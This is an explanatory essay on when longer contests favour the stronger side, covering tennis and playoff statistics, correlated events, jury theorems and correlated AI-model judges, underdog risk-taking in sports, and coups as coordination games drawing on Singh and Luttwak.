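Chance alone can explain how often players win a match with fewer points than their opponent. *Winning tennis matches with fewer points or games than the opponent* simulated players who tried equally hard on every point and had a fixed chance of winning each point on serve. Between almost equal players, up to 8% of best-of-five matches went to the player with fewer points. When the simulation included a realistic mix of players, the actual rate was well within the range it produced. Another proposed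 explanation is that players deliberately save energy. A strong server who has broken the opponent's serve can make little effort in the opponent's remaining service games, and Isner has said that he often does this. But the rate for men has barely changed since 1991, although serving has become more important over that time.

Wright and colleagues found that Federer had lost most of his matches in which the loser won more points, which seemed strange for such a successful player. The reason may be that good players usually win more points than their opponents, so when the points and the result disagree, they have usually lost the match. By the mirror-image argument, and ignoring the serve, a player with a 0.54 chance of winning each point is about 2.2 times as likely to lose a match with five more points than the opponent as to win one with five fewer.

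About 2% of men's and women's matches also go to the player who won fewer games. Novak Djokovic won the 2019 Wimbledon final with 32 games to Federer's 36. *A simple rule change could make professional tennis matches fairer*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and Mehmet Mars Seven studied more than 50,000 major tournament matches and proposed a "Grand Tiebreak" to deal with such cases.

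### Playoff series

A playoff series adds a second level of scoring to sports that otherwise just count goals, runs or points. The count decides who wins each game, but the margin has no effect on the series, just as winning a tennis set 6–0 is worth no more than winning it 7–6.

To calculate how much a series helps the better team, we need that team's chance of winning one game. *How often does the best team win?* estimates this from betting odds, which contain more information than a list of wins and losses. For example, the odds on one baseball game implied a 55.9% chance for the Chicago Cubs and 46.1% for the Arizona Diamondbacks. The two add up to 102% because the bookmaker keeps a margin, so dividing each by 1.02 gives 54.8% and 45.2%.

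The researchers then fitted a model in which the odds depend on home advantage and the difference between the two teams' strengths. Strengths can change from week to week and tend to move back towards the average between seasons. The researchers had first checked the odds against about ten seasons of results in each of the four leagues and found no sign of bias. Finally, they drew pairs of teams at random to find the better team's chance of winning a typical game on neutral ground.

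Those chances give the following results for a series of independent games. The last column shows how long a series must be for the better team to win as often as in a best-of-seven basketball series.

| League | Better team wins one game | Wins best-of-seven | Games needed to match basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 67% | 83% | 7 |
| American football | 64% | 78% | 11 |
| Hockey | 57% | 65% | 47 |
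| Baseball | 56% | 63% | 63 |

Baseball needs slightly more games here than the square rule's 56, because the rule doesn't account for the smaller random spread in basketball's more one-sided games. The study's tournament simulations gave about 75 games. Figures for typical pairings also don't show the large differences between pairings within a league. In about 27% of basketball pairings, the better team has more than a 75% chance of winning on neutral ground, while almost no baseball or hockey pairings are that uneven.

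A flat count would again be more reliable for the same number of games. If basketball teams played all seven games and added up their points, the better team in a typical pairing would win about 88% of the time instead of 83%. This assumes teams would play the same way, but a team far ahead would no longer have a reason to rest its best players.

A knockout tournament adds another layer, but the better side must win every round instead of a majority, so it is less likely to win the tournament than to win any single round. In the study's simulations of 16-team tournaments with best-of-seven series, the strongest team won the title about 37% of the time in basketball and American football, 19% in hockey and 17% in baseball.

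The same effect makes match length important at tennis's major tournaments, where the champion must win seven matches. A player who wins 55% of points against every opponent would win the title 71% of the time in best-of-five matches but only 52% in best-of-three. Yates suggests that this partly explains why 37 women, who play best-of-three matches, have won major singles titles since 2000, compared with 22 men. These counts also depend on how dominant the top players were, and Federer, Rafael Nadal and Djokovic won a large share of the men's titles in that period.

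## When does a longer contest fail to favour the stronger side?

The calculations for tennis matches and playoff series mostly assume that each point or game is independent of the others. If something affects many events at once, if the favourite's edge changes during the contest, or if one event outweighs the others, extra length may help the favourite less than the binomial formula predicts, and can even hurt the favourite's chances.

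### Good days and bad days

Suppose a favourite wins each event with probability 0.65 on a good day and 0.45 on a bad one. Good and bad days are equally common, and the whole contest takes place on one day. The favourite's average chance per event is 0.55, but its results differ greatly from those of a favourite whose chance is always 0.55.

| Number of events | Chance always 0.55 | Good and bad days |
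|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 11 | 63% | 61% |
| 27 | 70% | 62% |
| 101 | 84% | 58% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 50% |

In a very long contest, the side that is better on the day almost always wins. On the favourite's bad days that side is the underdog, so the favourite wins only about half of very long contests. Its chance of winning is highest at 27 events. Beyond that, extra events hurt it more on bad days than they help on good days, when it already wins nearly every contest.

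Changes in form hurt the favourite much less if its chance of winning each event stays above one half. If that chance is 0.59 on good days and 0.51 on bad ones, the average is still 0.55, and the favourite wins about 99% of contests of 10,001 events.

Spreading the contest over many days also helps the stronger side, because good and bad days average out. If the favourite in the table played one event on each of 1,001 days, it would win the contest 99.9% of the time.

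### The effective number of events

The correlation between two events, ρ, is how much they tend to have the same winner. In the example above, the favourite wins 56.8% of events after a win and 52.8% after a loss. The difference, 0.04, is ρ.

If each event has variance σ², the number of wins in n independent events has variance nσ². Correlation adds ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs of events, so the variance becomes nσ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. The share of events won then varies as much as it would in a contest with

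n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent events. This is the effective number of events. As n grows, it approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ, as *Odds Law* (2026) proves. In the example the ceiling is about 25. A contest of 101 events is worth 20 independent ones, and a contest of 1,001 is worth 24.

The ceiling depends on every pair of events being equally correlated, and *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) warns against treating it as a general limit. If form changes from day to day, a contest spread over seven days could be equivalent to up to about 175 independent events.

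The effective number describes how widely results spread, which isn't enough to determine who wins. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses it in the normal approximation to estimate how often a majority is right. For a very long contest in the example, that method gives the favourite a 69% chance of winning, but the true chance is 50%. *Odds Law* proves that the underdog's chance in a very long contest is the chance that shared circumstances put the favourite's probability of winning each event below one half. Two contests with the same correlation can therefore have very different upset rates.

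The easiest way to detect shared causes is to compare whole contests. Detecting a correlation of 0.04 between consecutive events takes about 2,500 pairs. But in contests of 101 events, the same correlation makes the variance of the number of wins five times what it would be if the events were independent, which would show clearly in about 20 contests between the same two sides.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

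In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet applied the binomial sum for a best-of-n contest to voting, with a correct vote in place of a won event. If jurors vote independently and each has the same probability, above one half, of being right, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger jury and almost certain to be right in a very large one.

Jurors' votes can be correlated even when the jurors never speak to each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) notes that jurors share evidence, concepts and even the noise and heat of the room. If a witness lies convincingly, most of the jurors may be wrong together. Under fairly weak assumptions, the chance that a very large jury is right equals the chance that the shared facts point to the correct answer, plus half the chance that they point neither way.

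In a 1989 model by Boland and colleagues, each juror sometimes copies an opinion leader. Suppose jurors who judge for themselves are right 60% of the time. If each juror copies the leader with probability 0.1, 54% of a large jury will vote correctly when the leader is wrong, so the majority is almost always right. If each copies with probability 0.2, only 48% will vote correctly when the leader is wrong, and the jury is no more reliable than the leader.

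In *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, Pivato (2017) reviews later work on the theorem. Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that very large juries are still almost always right if the average covariance between voters, a measure closely related to correlation, is small enough. Ladha and Sven Berg also studied jurors whose opinions follow the same pattern as draws from a Pólya urn. After each draw, the ball goes back with another of the same colour, so every success makes the next one more likely. In that model, even an infinitely large jury can be wrong, though it is more reliable than one juror.

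Suppose red and blue compete by drawing balls from an urn that starts with 11 red and 9 blue, and each ball drawn is returned with another of the same colour. Red has a 55% chance of winning the first draw but only a 68% chance of winning a very long contest, because early luck can give blue a lasting advantage. De Finetti's theorem implies that this process produces the same pattern of results as contests in which the favourite's form varies from one contest to the next but stays fixed within each. We therefore cannot tell from results alone whether a side gained strength from its early wins or was in good form from the start.

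Kaniovski (2008) finds that when votes are positively correlated, enlarging a jury can make it less accurate up to a certain size and more accurate beyond that.

### Nine judges worth two

Some of the largest measured correlations come from panels of AI models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similar models could not raise that number above about 2.6.

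All nine models were wrong on 51 questions. If their errors had been independent, we would expect fewer than one such question and a majority vote that was right about 94% of the time. The majority was actually right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Human annotators were less correlated on the same dataset, with votes equivalent to 5.8 independent votes.

Hard questions could make the models fail together even if they had nothing else in common. To test this, Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions of similar difficulty, which kept its error rate but broke any other link with the other models. None of the 10,000 shuffles produced a correlation as high as the actual one, and their average correlation was only 0.06.

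*Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a more extreme case of three models forecasting the same stocks. The correlation was 0.96, so the three were equivalent to 1.03 independent forecasters. Their majority was right 59.9% of the time, rather than the 64.9% expected if they were independent.

### Does winning one point help a player win the next?

In tennis the measured departures from independence are much smaller. Klaassen and Magnus modelled almost 90,000 points played at Wimbledon from 1992 to 1995, allowing for differences in the players' quality. Players were more likely to win a point after winning the previous one, and servers did worse on important points. Both effects were stronger for weaker players, but they were small enough that treating points as independent remained a good approximation for many purposes.

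*Are Top ATP Players Non-IID?* (2020) describes a simpler test. The test takes the share of points each player won on serve in a match, simulates how many service games they would have won if those points were independent, and compares the result with the actual number. In one match, Djokovic won 70% of his points on serve and 90% of his service games, which is what the formula for a game predicts.

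Among the top 50 men from 2018 to early 2020, big servers such as Reilly Opelka, Nick Kyrgios and Isner had the largest positive gaps in the test, perhaps because they save their best serves for important points. Pablo Carreño Busta once won 17 percentage points more of his service games than expected, but a player serves only about ten games in a typical best-of-three match, so that is fewer than two extra games. Luck could easily produce a gap like this in one match out of many.

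The gaps between predicted and actual results are smaller when averaged over more games. Among the 16 semifinalists in Newton and Keller's data, the share of service games won typically differed from the prediction by about 2.4 percentage points. These gaps went in both directions and averaged only about a quarter of a percentage point.

Short streaks also matter less than a whole day of good or bad form. Suppose winning a point, compared with losing it, raises a player's chance of winning the next by 0.04 and has no other effect. The correlation is then 0.04 between consecutive points but only 0.0016 between points two apart, and the effective number of points is about 8% lower than the actual number, however long the match lasts. If a day's form instead produced a correlation of 0.04 between every pair of points, the effective number could not exceed 25. A test for independence should therefore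 compare events that are far apart, such as those in the first and last sets, as well as consecutive ones.

### Leads that shrink

In *Scoring dynamics across professional team sports* (2013), Merritt and Clauset studied 1.28 million scores in more than 40,000 games of American football, hockey and basketball. For each size of lead, they counted how often the leading team scored next.

In American football and hockey, teams with larger leads were more likely to score next. The chance rose by about 0.2 percentage points per point of lead in professional football and 0.5 in college football, so a team leading by 14 points had roughly a 53% chance of scoring next in the professional game and 57% in the college game.

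Differences in skill can produce this pattern even without momentum. Suppose the stronger team in every match has a fixed 0.6 chance of getting each score. The first team to score is the stronger one 60% of the time, so the chance that the same team scores next is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%. A larger lead makes it more likely that the leader is the stronger team, so the leader's chance of scoring next is higher. College teams differ more in ability than professional ones, which fits the steeper rise in college football.

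In professional basketball, the leading team became less likely to score next as its lead grew. The effect was strong enough that the two teams' shares of the scores were closer to equal than if a fair coin had decided each score. Fixed differences in skill cannot produce this pattern. Merritt and Clauset think the most likely reason is that basketball teams rest their best players when ahead and bring them back when behind, though they did not test this directly. Giving up the ball after scoring does not seem to explain the pattern, because teams also do this in American football, where leads do not shrink.

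They call basketball the least predictable of these sports because their model needed more than 40 scores to pick the winner 80% of the time, compared with three in football. But a basketball game has about 92 scores and a professional football game about seven, so in both sports the model reached 80% after roughly two fifths of the game. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that shrinking leads make basketball less predictable than football. Basketball's low upset rate also suggests that these shrinking leads don't cancel out the advantage of so many scores.

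A stronger pull towards a level score would limit how much a longer contest helps the favourite. Suppose the favourite has a 0.55 chance of winning the next event when the scores are level, and each event of lead lowers the leading side's chance by 0.01. Once the favourite is five ahead, both sides are equally likely to win the next event. In a long contest, the favourite's lead fluctuates around five with a standard deviation of about five, so it wins about 84% of the time. Further play barely changes that figure, whereas it would keep rising towards 100% if the favourite's chance of winning each event stayed at 0.55.

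### Tiredness and learning

An edge can also change with time, whatever the score. The favourite may tire, or the weaker side may learn how to play against it. Suppose the favourite wins each of the first 51 events with probability 0.6, and the underdog then learns enough to make every later event 50–50. The favourite wins 93% of contests that end after 51 events, 77% of those that last 201 and 63% of those that last 1,001. Its chances fall because its average lead stops growing at about ten events, while the random variation around that lead keeps increasing.

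An underdog that learns enough to gain an edge becomes the favourite if the contest is long enough. This could happen if a stronger country loses the will to keep fighting a long war, or if people find a flaw in a game-playing program that they can exploit repeatedly.

We can detect such a change by comparing the favourite's share of early events with its share of late ones across many contests. The comparison must include contests that ended early. Otherwise, in a format that stops when one side is far enough ahead, the late events come only from close contests, and the favourite may seem to get weaker when its chance hasn't changed.

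Merritt and Clauset found that teams in these sports score slightly more often as some periods go on, which they suggest may reflect learning. But both teams can learn at once, so more frequent scoring does not imply that either side's edge has changed.

### One event that outweighs the rest

Suppose a contest has 100 events worth one point each and one final event worth more. The favourite wins each event with probability 0.55, and the side with more points wins the contest.

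| Value of the final event | Favourite wins the contest |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 84% |
| 11 points | 75% |
| 31 points | 56% |
| 101 points | 55% |

A final event worth 31 points, coming after 100 small ones, decides nearly every contest even though it makes up less than a quarter of the total points. The favourite leads by an average of ten points after the first 100 events, with a standard deviation of about ten, so a lead of more than 30 for either side is rare. With 10,000 small events, the favourite's average lead would be about 1,000, and a final event worth 31 points would hardly matter.

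The scores in most team sports are much more equal in value. In Merritt and Clauset's data, 62% of the scores in professional American football were worth seven points and 31% were worth three. In basketball, 74% were worth two. We can estimate the effective number of scores by multiplying the actual number by the square of the average value and dividing by the average of the squared values. Unequal values reduce the effective number by about 10% in professional football and 6% in basketball.

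Merritt and Clauset also compared each team's share of the points with its share of the scoring events. They found that the two shares were distributed almost identically across games and concluded that the point values of individual scores rarely decide who wins. Similar distributions don't prove this, because the two shares could still differ in particular games. It would be more direct to count how often the team with fewer scoring events won, or to remove the most valuable event from each contest and see how often the winner changed.

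These tests can only measure events that have already happened. If one contest in a hundred contains an event large enough to outweigh everything else, a record of 50 contests has a 61% chance of including no such event. An analyst using that record would then overestimate how safe the favourite is in a long contest.

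## What should the weaker side do, and what should the stronger side do?

The calculations so far mostly treat each side's way of playing as fixed, but competitors can often choose how much risk to take. An underdog that plays in its usual way loses on average. It can win more often by making its results less predictable, even if its average result is slightly worse.

Suppose a team is on average 10 points worse than its opponent, and the margin varies between matches with a standard deviation of 12 points. If margins follow a normal distribution, the team wins when its result is at least 10/12, or 0.83, standard deviations above its average, which happens about 20% of the time. A riskier plan makes the team one point worse on average but raises the standard deviation to 16 points. The team now needs a result only 11/16, or 0.69, standard deviations above its average, so it wins about 25%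 of the time. The riskier plan would improve the team's chances as long as it lowered the average margin by less than 3.3 points.

With the riskier plan, the team also loses by more than 30 points in 12% of matches instead of 5%, but this doesn't matter if only winning counts.

The favourite should instead make the result less variable. A team that is 10 points better on average wins 80% of the time when the standard deviation of the margin is 12 points. If it plays cautiously and cuts the standard deviation to 9 points, it wins 84% of the time, even if its average margin falls by one point.

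*Optimal Strategy in Basketball* (2015) compares ten two-point shots with ten three-point shots for a team that makes 60% of its twos and 40% of its threes, and so averages 12 points either way. The variance is 9.6 for the twos and 21.6 for the threes. If the team needs 18 points, it gets them 17% of the time with threes and 5% with twos. If it needs only 8, it gets them 95% of the time with twos and 83% with threes.

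### How much should an underdog give up?

Risky plays usually cost something on average, so an underdog has to decide how much to pay for extra variance. Skinner (2011), in *Scoring Strategies for the Underdog*, gives a rule for this. The team should choose the plan with the highest value of

Z = (μ − μₒ)/√(σ² + σₒ²),

where μ and σ² are the average and variance of its own score, and μₒ and σₒ² are those of its opponent's. Z is the team's average lead divided by the random spread, and it is negative for an underdog. If plays are independent, each attempt at a play worth v points with a chance p of success adds vp to the average and v²p(1 − p) to the variance.

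In one of Skinner's examples, a basketball team makes 50% of its two-point shots and 30% of its threes, while its opponent takes only twos and makes 55%.

| Type of shot | Average points per shot | Variance per shot |
|---|---|---|
| Underdog's twos | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Underdog's threes | 0.90 | 1.89 |
| Favourite's twos | 1.10 | 0.99 |

Suppose the underdog is s points behind and each team has N possessions left. If the underdog shoots twos, it expects to finish s + 0.1N points behind, and the variance of the margin is 1.99N. If it shoots threes, it expects to finish s + 0.2N points behind, with a variance of 2.88N. The two plans have the same Z when s = 0.39N, so with 20 possessions left, the underdog should switch to threes once it is about eight points behind.

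Switching to threes too early lowers the underdog's chance of winning. If the scores are level with 20 possessions left, it wins about 38% of the time with twos and 30% with threes. Threes become the better choice only when its chance has fallen to about 6%. If it is 12 points behind, they raise its chance from 1.3% to just 1.8%. When threes lower the team's average score by a tenth, they help only a team that has almost lost. If the team made a third of its threes instead of 30%, they would not lower its average score, and it should shoot them whenever it expected to lose.

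Long shots play a larger role in Skinner's example from American football. A team can choose a run that gains 3 yards with probability 0.9, a short pass that gains 10 yards with probability 0.25, or a long pass that gains 50 yards with probability 0.02. The run gains the most on average, but ten runs gain at most 30 yards. If the team needs 40 yards in ten plays, short passes succeed 22% of the time and long passes 18%. If it needs 50 yards, short passes succeed only 8% of the time, while long passes still succeed 18% of the time because only one has to work.

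### Shortening and lengthening the contest

An underdog can also improve its chances by reducing the number of decisive events. Skinner considers a basketball team that makes 50% of its shots against an opponent that makes 55%. Both normally take 16 seconds per possession, but the weaker team could hold the ball for the full 24 seconds the rules allow. With 16 minutes left and the score tied, this cuts possessions from 30 to 24 each and raises the weaker team's chance of winning from about 35% to 36%. The gain is small, and it disappears if waiting leads to worse shots.

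A team that is behind may instead need more events, to have time to catch up. In the same example, holding the ball stops helping once the weaker team is about 2.7 points behind. So the best choice depends on the score as well as on which team is better.

The favourite generally benefits from extra play. Inpredictable's *Underdogs Shouldn't Play for Overtime* counts how often underdogs won games that were level at the end of normal time, grouping the underdogs by how many points bookmakers expected them to lose by.

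| Expected defeat | Professional football | College football | Professional basketball | College basketball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 points | 46% of 200 games | 48% of 122 | 48% of 423 | 44% of 854 |
| 5 to 10 points | 42% of 129 | 42% of 104 | 33% of 289 | 35% of 523 |
| 10 points or more | 38% of 20 | 35% of 92 | 32% of 38 | 27% of 203 |

A team that has drawn level with a much stronger opponent is still the weaker team. Heavy underdogs did worst in all four leagues, although 20 games of professional football are too few to show much on their own.

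Overtime is still better for an underdog than a whole new game. In college basketball, a game lasts 40 minutes and overtime lasts five. A team that is 10 points worse over a full game, with a standard deviation of 12 points, has a 20% chance of winning one. At the same scoring rates, it would have about a 38% chance in overtime. The actual overtime figure is lower, at 27%, partly because it includes much weaker teams.

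Underdogs should therefore be willing to take risks to avoid overtime. Suppose a basketball team is two points behind with one shot left. If it has a 50% chance of making a two-point shot and a 32% chance of winning in overtime, trying to tie gives it a 16% chance of victory. A three-point shot with a 30% chance of going in would almost double that. Inpredictable criticises the Tampa Bay Buccaneers, an American football team, for not taking such a risk. They were 15.5-point underdogs against Seattle, and the score was level with about 40 seconds left. They needed three yards to keep the ball, but they kicked it away and lost in overtime.

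A favourite that is ahead may even gain by letting its opponent score more on average. Skinner discusses deliberate fouls, which give the opponent two free throws worth a point each instead of a two-point attempt. If the opponent makes 55% of free throws and 50% of two-pointers, each foul raises the opponent's average score on that possession by 0.1 points but halves its variance. With ten possessions left, fouling helps once the favourite leads by more than about six points. The favourite is then already very likely to win, so fouling adds less than half a percentage point to its chances.

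### Pulling the goalkeeper

Ice hockey is a clearer test of whether losing teams take enough risk. A team losing near the end often replaces its goalkeeper with an extra attacker, which makes it more likely to score but leaves its goal empty. *Strategies for Pulling the Goalie in Hockey* (Beaudoin and Swartz, 2010) uses data from every National Hockey League game in the 2007–08 season. Teams with an extra attacker scored about once every 8.5 minutes, compared with once every 27 minutes when both teams were at full strength, but they conceded about once every three minutes.

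Pulling the goalkeeper makes a team's average goal difference worse, but the league gives no points for a defeat in normal time, whatever the margin. A win earns two points, and a loss in overtime or a shootout earns one. Beaudoin and Swartz simulated 150 million games for each strategy. For example, an away team that was a goal behind with three minutes left averaged 0.253 points if it pulled its goalkeeper at once and 0.205 if it waited until the last minute, as teams usually do. Over a whole season, pulling earlier added about 1 to 1.5 points for a team that would otherwise average 84.

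In *Pulling the Goalie*, Asness and Brown (2018) work out the best time to pull the goalkeeper by starting at the end of the game and moving back in ten-second steps. At each step, they compare the average points from pulling the goalkeeper now and from waiting, assuming the coach makes the best choice at every later step. In a March 2018 draft, they recommend pulling the goalkeeper with 5 minutes 40 seconds left when one goal behind and 11 minutes 40 seconds left when two behind.

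The best time to pull the goalkeeper depends on the scoring rates. The draft gives a team with an extra attacker a 1.18% chance of scoring in each ten seconds and its opponent a 2.58% chance. Zaman and Tan, in *A Modification to Pull the Goalie*, quote 1.97% and 4.30% from another version, which recommends that a team one goal behind pull its goalkeeper with 6 minutes 10 seconds left. They find that if play restarts near the opponent's goal, the team should do so with more than nine minutes left.

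Actual results fit the higher scoring rates better. Hockey Graphs' *The State of Goalie Pulling in the NHL* (2020) finds that teams one goal behind tied or won about 15% of the time after pulling their goalkeepers, in data from the 2013–14 season to March 2020. Teams usually pulled their goalkeepers with roughly 90 seconds left. At 90 seconds, the higher rates imply a 14% chance of scoring the next goal in time, and the lower rates imply 9%. A team that kept its goalkeeper would have had about a 6% chance.

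Pulling the goalkeeper much earlier helps only a little. At the higher rates, a team with six minutes left has a 28% chance of scoring the next goal if it pulls its goalkeeper at once, compared with 25% if it waits until 90 seconds remain.

Coaches have moved towards the recommended strategy by pulling their goalkeepers earlier. The Spokesman-Review's *Here’s why the Kraken and other NHL teams are pulling goalies earlier* (2022) reports that the average time left when teams did so rose from 1 minute 13 seconds in 2013–14 to 1 minute 37 seconds in 2021. Empty-net goals rose from 2.4% of all goals in 2005–06 to 7.0% early in the 2024–25 season, according to Daily Faceoff's *The rise of empty net goals is changing the NHL*.

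Coaches may be cautious partly because failures are much more visible than successes. Deseret News' *Why do hockey teams pull the goalie* (2025) counts 34 games in 2023–24 in which a team tied the score late with an extra attacker and went on to win, compared with 446 goals into empty nets. Most of those 446 goals only made a defeat larger. Beaudoin and Swartz note that fans and the media judge coaches by results even when their decisions are sensible, and Skinner points out that a humiliating loss can get a coach fired.

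A thesis on six seasons, *Does Pulling the Goalie Lead to a Playoff Appearance*, finds no significant link between well-timed pulls and a team's points or its chance of reaching the playoffs. This is weak evidence against the strategy, because the expected gain is a point or two per season, while luck typically changes a team's total by about eight points.

### Trailing basketball teams

National Basketball Association teams seem to take too much risk in some situations. Grund, Höcker and Zimmermann (2010), in *Risk Taking Behavior in Tournaments*, measured risk in the 2007–08 season by the share of shots that were three-pointers. Trailing teams attempted more threes, but this improved their chance of winning only when they were far behind. RWTH Aachen's *Wann lohnt sich erhöhte Risikobereitschaft* (2013) reports that trailing teams that kept playing normally were more likely to win than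 those that took more risks.

This fits Skinner's calculation, in which threes that slightly lower a team's expected score help only when the team is far behind. But teams did not choose their shots at random. A team may shoot more threes because its opponent is defending well near the basket, and such a team would probably have lost anyway.

Goldman and Rao's *Live by the Three, Die by the Three* reaches a more favourable conclusion about trailing teams. In four years of play-by-play data, trailing teams accepted a lower success rate on threes, relative to twos, when they had more reason to take risks. Leading teams became more cautious as their lead shrank, when they should have become less so. The two studies do not directly contradict each other, because Grund and colleagues looked at whether extra threes led to wins, while Goldman and Rao looked at how teams traded success for risk.

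Teams also choose threes when the extra point is useless. *Decisions in the Basketball Endgame* (2025) examines last possessions from 2010 to 2025 in which the team with the ball was tied or one point behind, so any basket would put it ahead. In the three most recent seasons, players other than the star made more than 40% of their two-point shots in these situations, while stars made barely 30% of their threes. Yet stars took threes nearly three times as often as in 2010–2013. More twos would probably help, though perhaps by less than this gap suggests, because defenders would start to expect them.

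### Weightlifters

Weightlifting lets researchers separate the risk an athlete takes from how well the athlete performs, because lifters choose a weight before each attempt. They have three attempts at each of two types of lift, and their best lift of each type counts towards their total. A heavier weight brings a better score if the lift succeeds but makes failure more likely.

Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 weightlifters at the Olympics and the world and European championships from 1990 to 2006. They compared each athlete's choices at different stages of the same competition to account for differences in ability and in form on the day. Athletes chose weights about 1.8 kg heavier when they were in sixth place than when they were in first, a difference equal to half the usual increase between attempts. Simpler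 estimates gave a difference of about 0.9 kg. Below sixth place, athletes took less risk, perhaps because they had little hope of catching the leaders.

Medals seem to explain part of this pattern. Among neighbouring places, risk differed most between first and second and between third and fourth. An athlete in fourth place, unlike one in third, has no medal to lose.

The leaders also performed worse under pressure. At the same weight, an athlete in sixth place was at least 10 percentage points more likely to succeed than when in first. Each extra kilogram lowered the chance of success by about one percentage point, so the extra risk athletes took in sixth place lowered it by only about two points. The study shows that athletes respond to their position, but it does not test whether those who took more risk won more medals.

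### When extra risk does not help

Risk raises an underdog's chances by making the margin between the two sides more variable. If the same luck affects both sides, making the underdog's own results more variable may not help it much. Suppose two investment funds compete for the higher return over a year, and the trailing fund buys volatile shares that its rival already owns. If the shares rise, both funds gain, and the trailing fund may be no closer to catching up.

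The variance of the margin is

σ² + σₒ² − 2ρσσₒ,

where σ and σₒ are the standard deviations of the two sides' results and ρ is the correlation between them. Skinner's formula assumes that ρ is zero. If it is 0.9, and the favourite's standard deviation is 12, raising the underdog's from 8 to 12 actually lowers the standard deviation of the margin from 5.9 to 5.4.

A favourite can benefit from copying its opponent. In a sailing race between two boats, the leader often stays close to the boat behind so that both get the same wind. The trailing boat can then gain much less by trying another part of the course.

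Opponents can also make a risky choice less effective. In one of Skinner's examples, a team makes nearly 50% of its threes if it rarely attempts them, but only 10% if it attempts nothing else, because defenders adjust. With many possessions left, the team should take threes on about 21% of them. It should take more when it is far behind with little time left, but shooting only threes would cut its average score by more than two thirds.

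Small independent risks tend to cancel out in a long contest, so an underdog with many plays left should mostly try to improve its average. A few large risks help it more than many small ones, for the same reason that bold play works in roulette. An underdog may not need to add risk if the contest is very short. Jordan Smith, for example, won the One Point Slam by playing safely and waiting for mistakes.

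### Gambling for resurrection

*There is no ‘I’ in team*, a study of basketball players' contracts, explains that economists use the term "gambling for resurrection" for large risks taken by people who have little left to lose. For example, the managers of a bank that is about to fail may make very risky loans. If the loans pay off, the managers keep their jobs, and if not, the bank's creditors bear most of the extra loss.

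George Downs and David Rocke applied this idea to war in 1994. A leader who expects to lose power after any defeat has a reason to keep fighting, even when the country would be better off making peace. Suppose a government can accept a moderate defeat or launch an offensive with a 20% chance of victory and an 80% chance of disaster. If either defeat would remove the leader, he has no chance of staying in power if he makes peace and a 20% chance if he attacks. He may therefore choose the offensive even if a disaster would be far worse for the country than a moderate defeat. A hockey coach can also ignore the size of a defeat, but a larger defeat in war does more harm to other people.

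In *War and Punishment* (2000), Hein Goemans argues that this incentive depends on the type of government. Democratic leaders often lose office after a defeat but can usually expect to keep their lives and freedom. Highly repressive dictators may stay in power after a moderate defeat. Leaders of governments between these extremes have the strongest reason to gamble, because even a moderate defeat may lead to exile, prison or death. They may refuse to accept modest losses and choose strategies with a small chance of a large success.

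Goemans's main example is Germany in the First World War. In 1917 it began sinking merchant ships without warning, including those of neutral countries, which helped bring the United States into the war. In the spring of 1918 it launched large offensives in the west before most American troops could arrive. These decisions fit the theory, but they don't prove that leaders knowingly took a long shot to save themselves, because leaders who misjudged the odds could have made the same decisions. German naval leaders had predicted that submarines would force Britain to make peace within months, so they may have overestimated the chance of success.

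## Are armed conflicts decided by a few early moves?

A coup can replace a government in an afternoon, while the Second World War lasted six years. No rules set the number of decisive events in an armed conflict, so it depends largely on what the first moves destroy and how everyone else responds.

### Coups as coordination games

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why some military coups succeed and others fail. A coup usually begins with a small part of the army, before most units have taken a side. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* explains that officers in the undecided units can hardly tell whether the coup will work, and that choosing the wrong side is extremely dangerous.

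Singh treats this as a coordination game, in which each person does best by making the same choice as everyone else. Suppose an officer values being on the winning side at 1, and values backing the government, which he prefers, at a further 0.2. If he thinks the coup has a chance p of success, joining it is worth p and staying loyal is worth 1 − p + 0.2, so he joins if p is above 0.6. If every officer reasons this way and puts the coup's chance at 55%, they all stay loyal and it fails. If news raises their estimate to 65%, they all join and it succeeds, even though they would all have preferred the government to survive.

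One older theory holds that a coup is like a battle, which the stronger force wins, and another that it is like an election, in which soldiers back the side they agree with. Singh tested both against coup attempts from 1950 to 2000 and found both inadequate, according to a review in War on the Rocks. Most of the officers he interviewed said that they had picked the side more likely to win, and that their political beliefs had little to do with the choice. His main example is Ghana, which has had about ten coups and attempts, as Anderson (2016) notes. Such interviews are imperfect evidence, because an officer who helped overthrow a government has reason to say that he was only protecting his men.

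The theory explains why plotters rush to the radio station. In an interview quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Why Twitter Isn’t Good for Coups* (2019), Singh says that plotters must convince each officer that everyone else expects the coup to succeed. A public broadcast can do this because each listener knows the others have heard it too. Social media is less useful because nobody knows who else has seen a post. Singh told WNYC Studios' *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* that the best message is "we have already succeeded".

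Coordination greatly reduces the number of decisive events. If 101 army units each sided with the government independently with probability 0.55, the government would have a majority 84% of the time. If every unit instead followed the first convincing broadcast, and the government had a 0.55 chance of making it, the government would survive only 55% of the time, because that one event would decide what all 101 units did.

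### Luttwak's handbook

Edward Luttwak, a military strategist, gives a more practical account in *Coup d'État* (2016), a revised edition of his 1968 handbook. He advises plotters to work out which units could reach the capital in time to stop them, win over some of those units, and keep the rest away by cutting communications and blocking roads and airports. The plotters must also arrest the main leaders and seize a few important buildings. A small force can then succeed because most of the army is too far away or too poorly informed to intervene.

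Luttwak and Singh both treat the first hours of a coup as decisive, but for different reasons. Luttwak thinks a loyal brigade matters if it can reach the capital, while Singh thinks it matters if its commander expects other brigades to fight. If a coup carried out with AI needed fewer soldiers, it would depend less on what soldiers expect.

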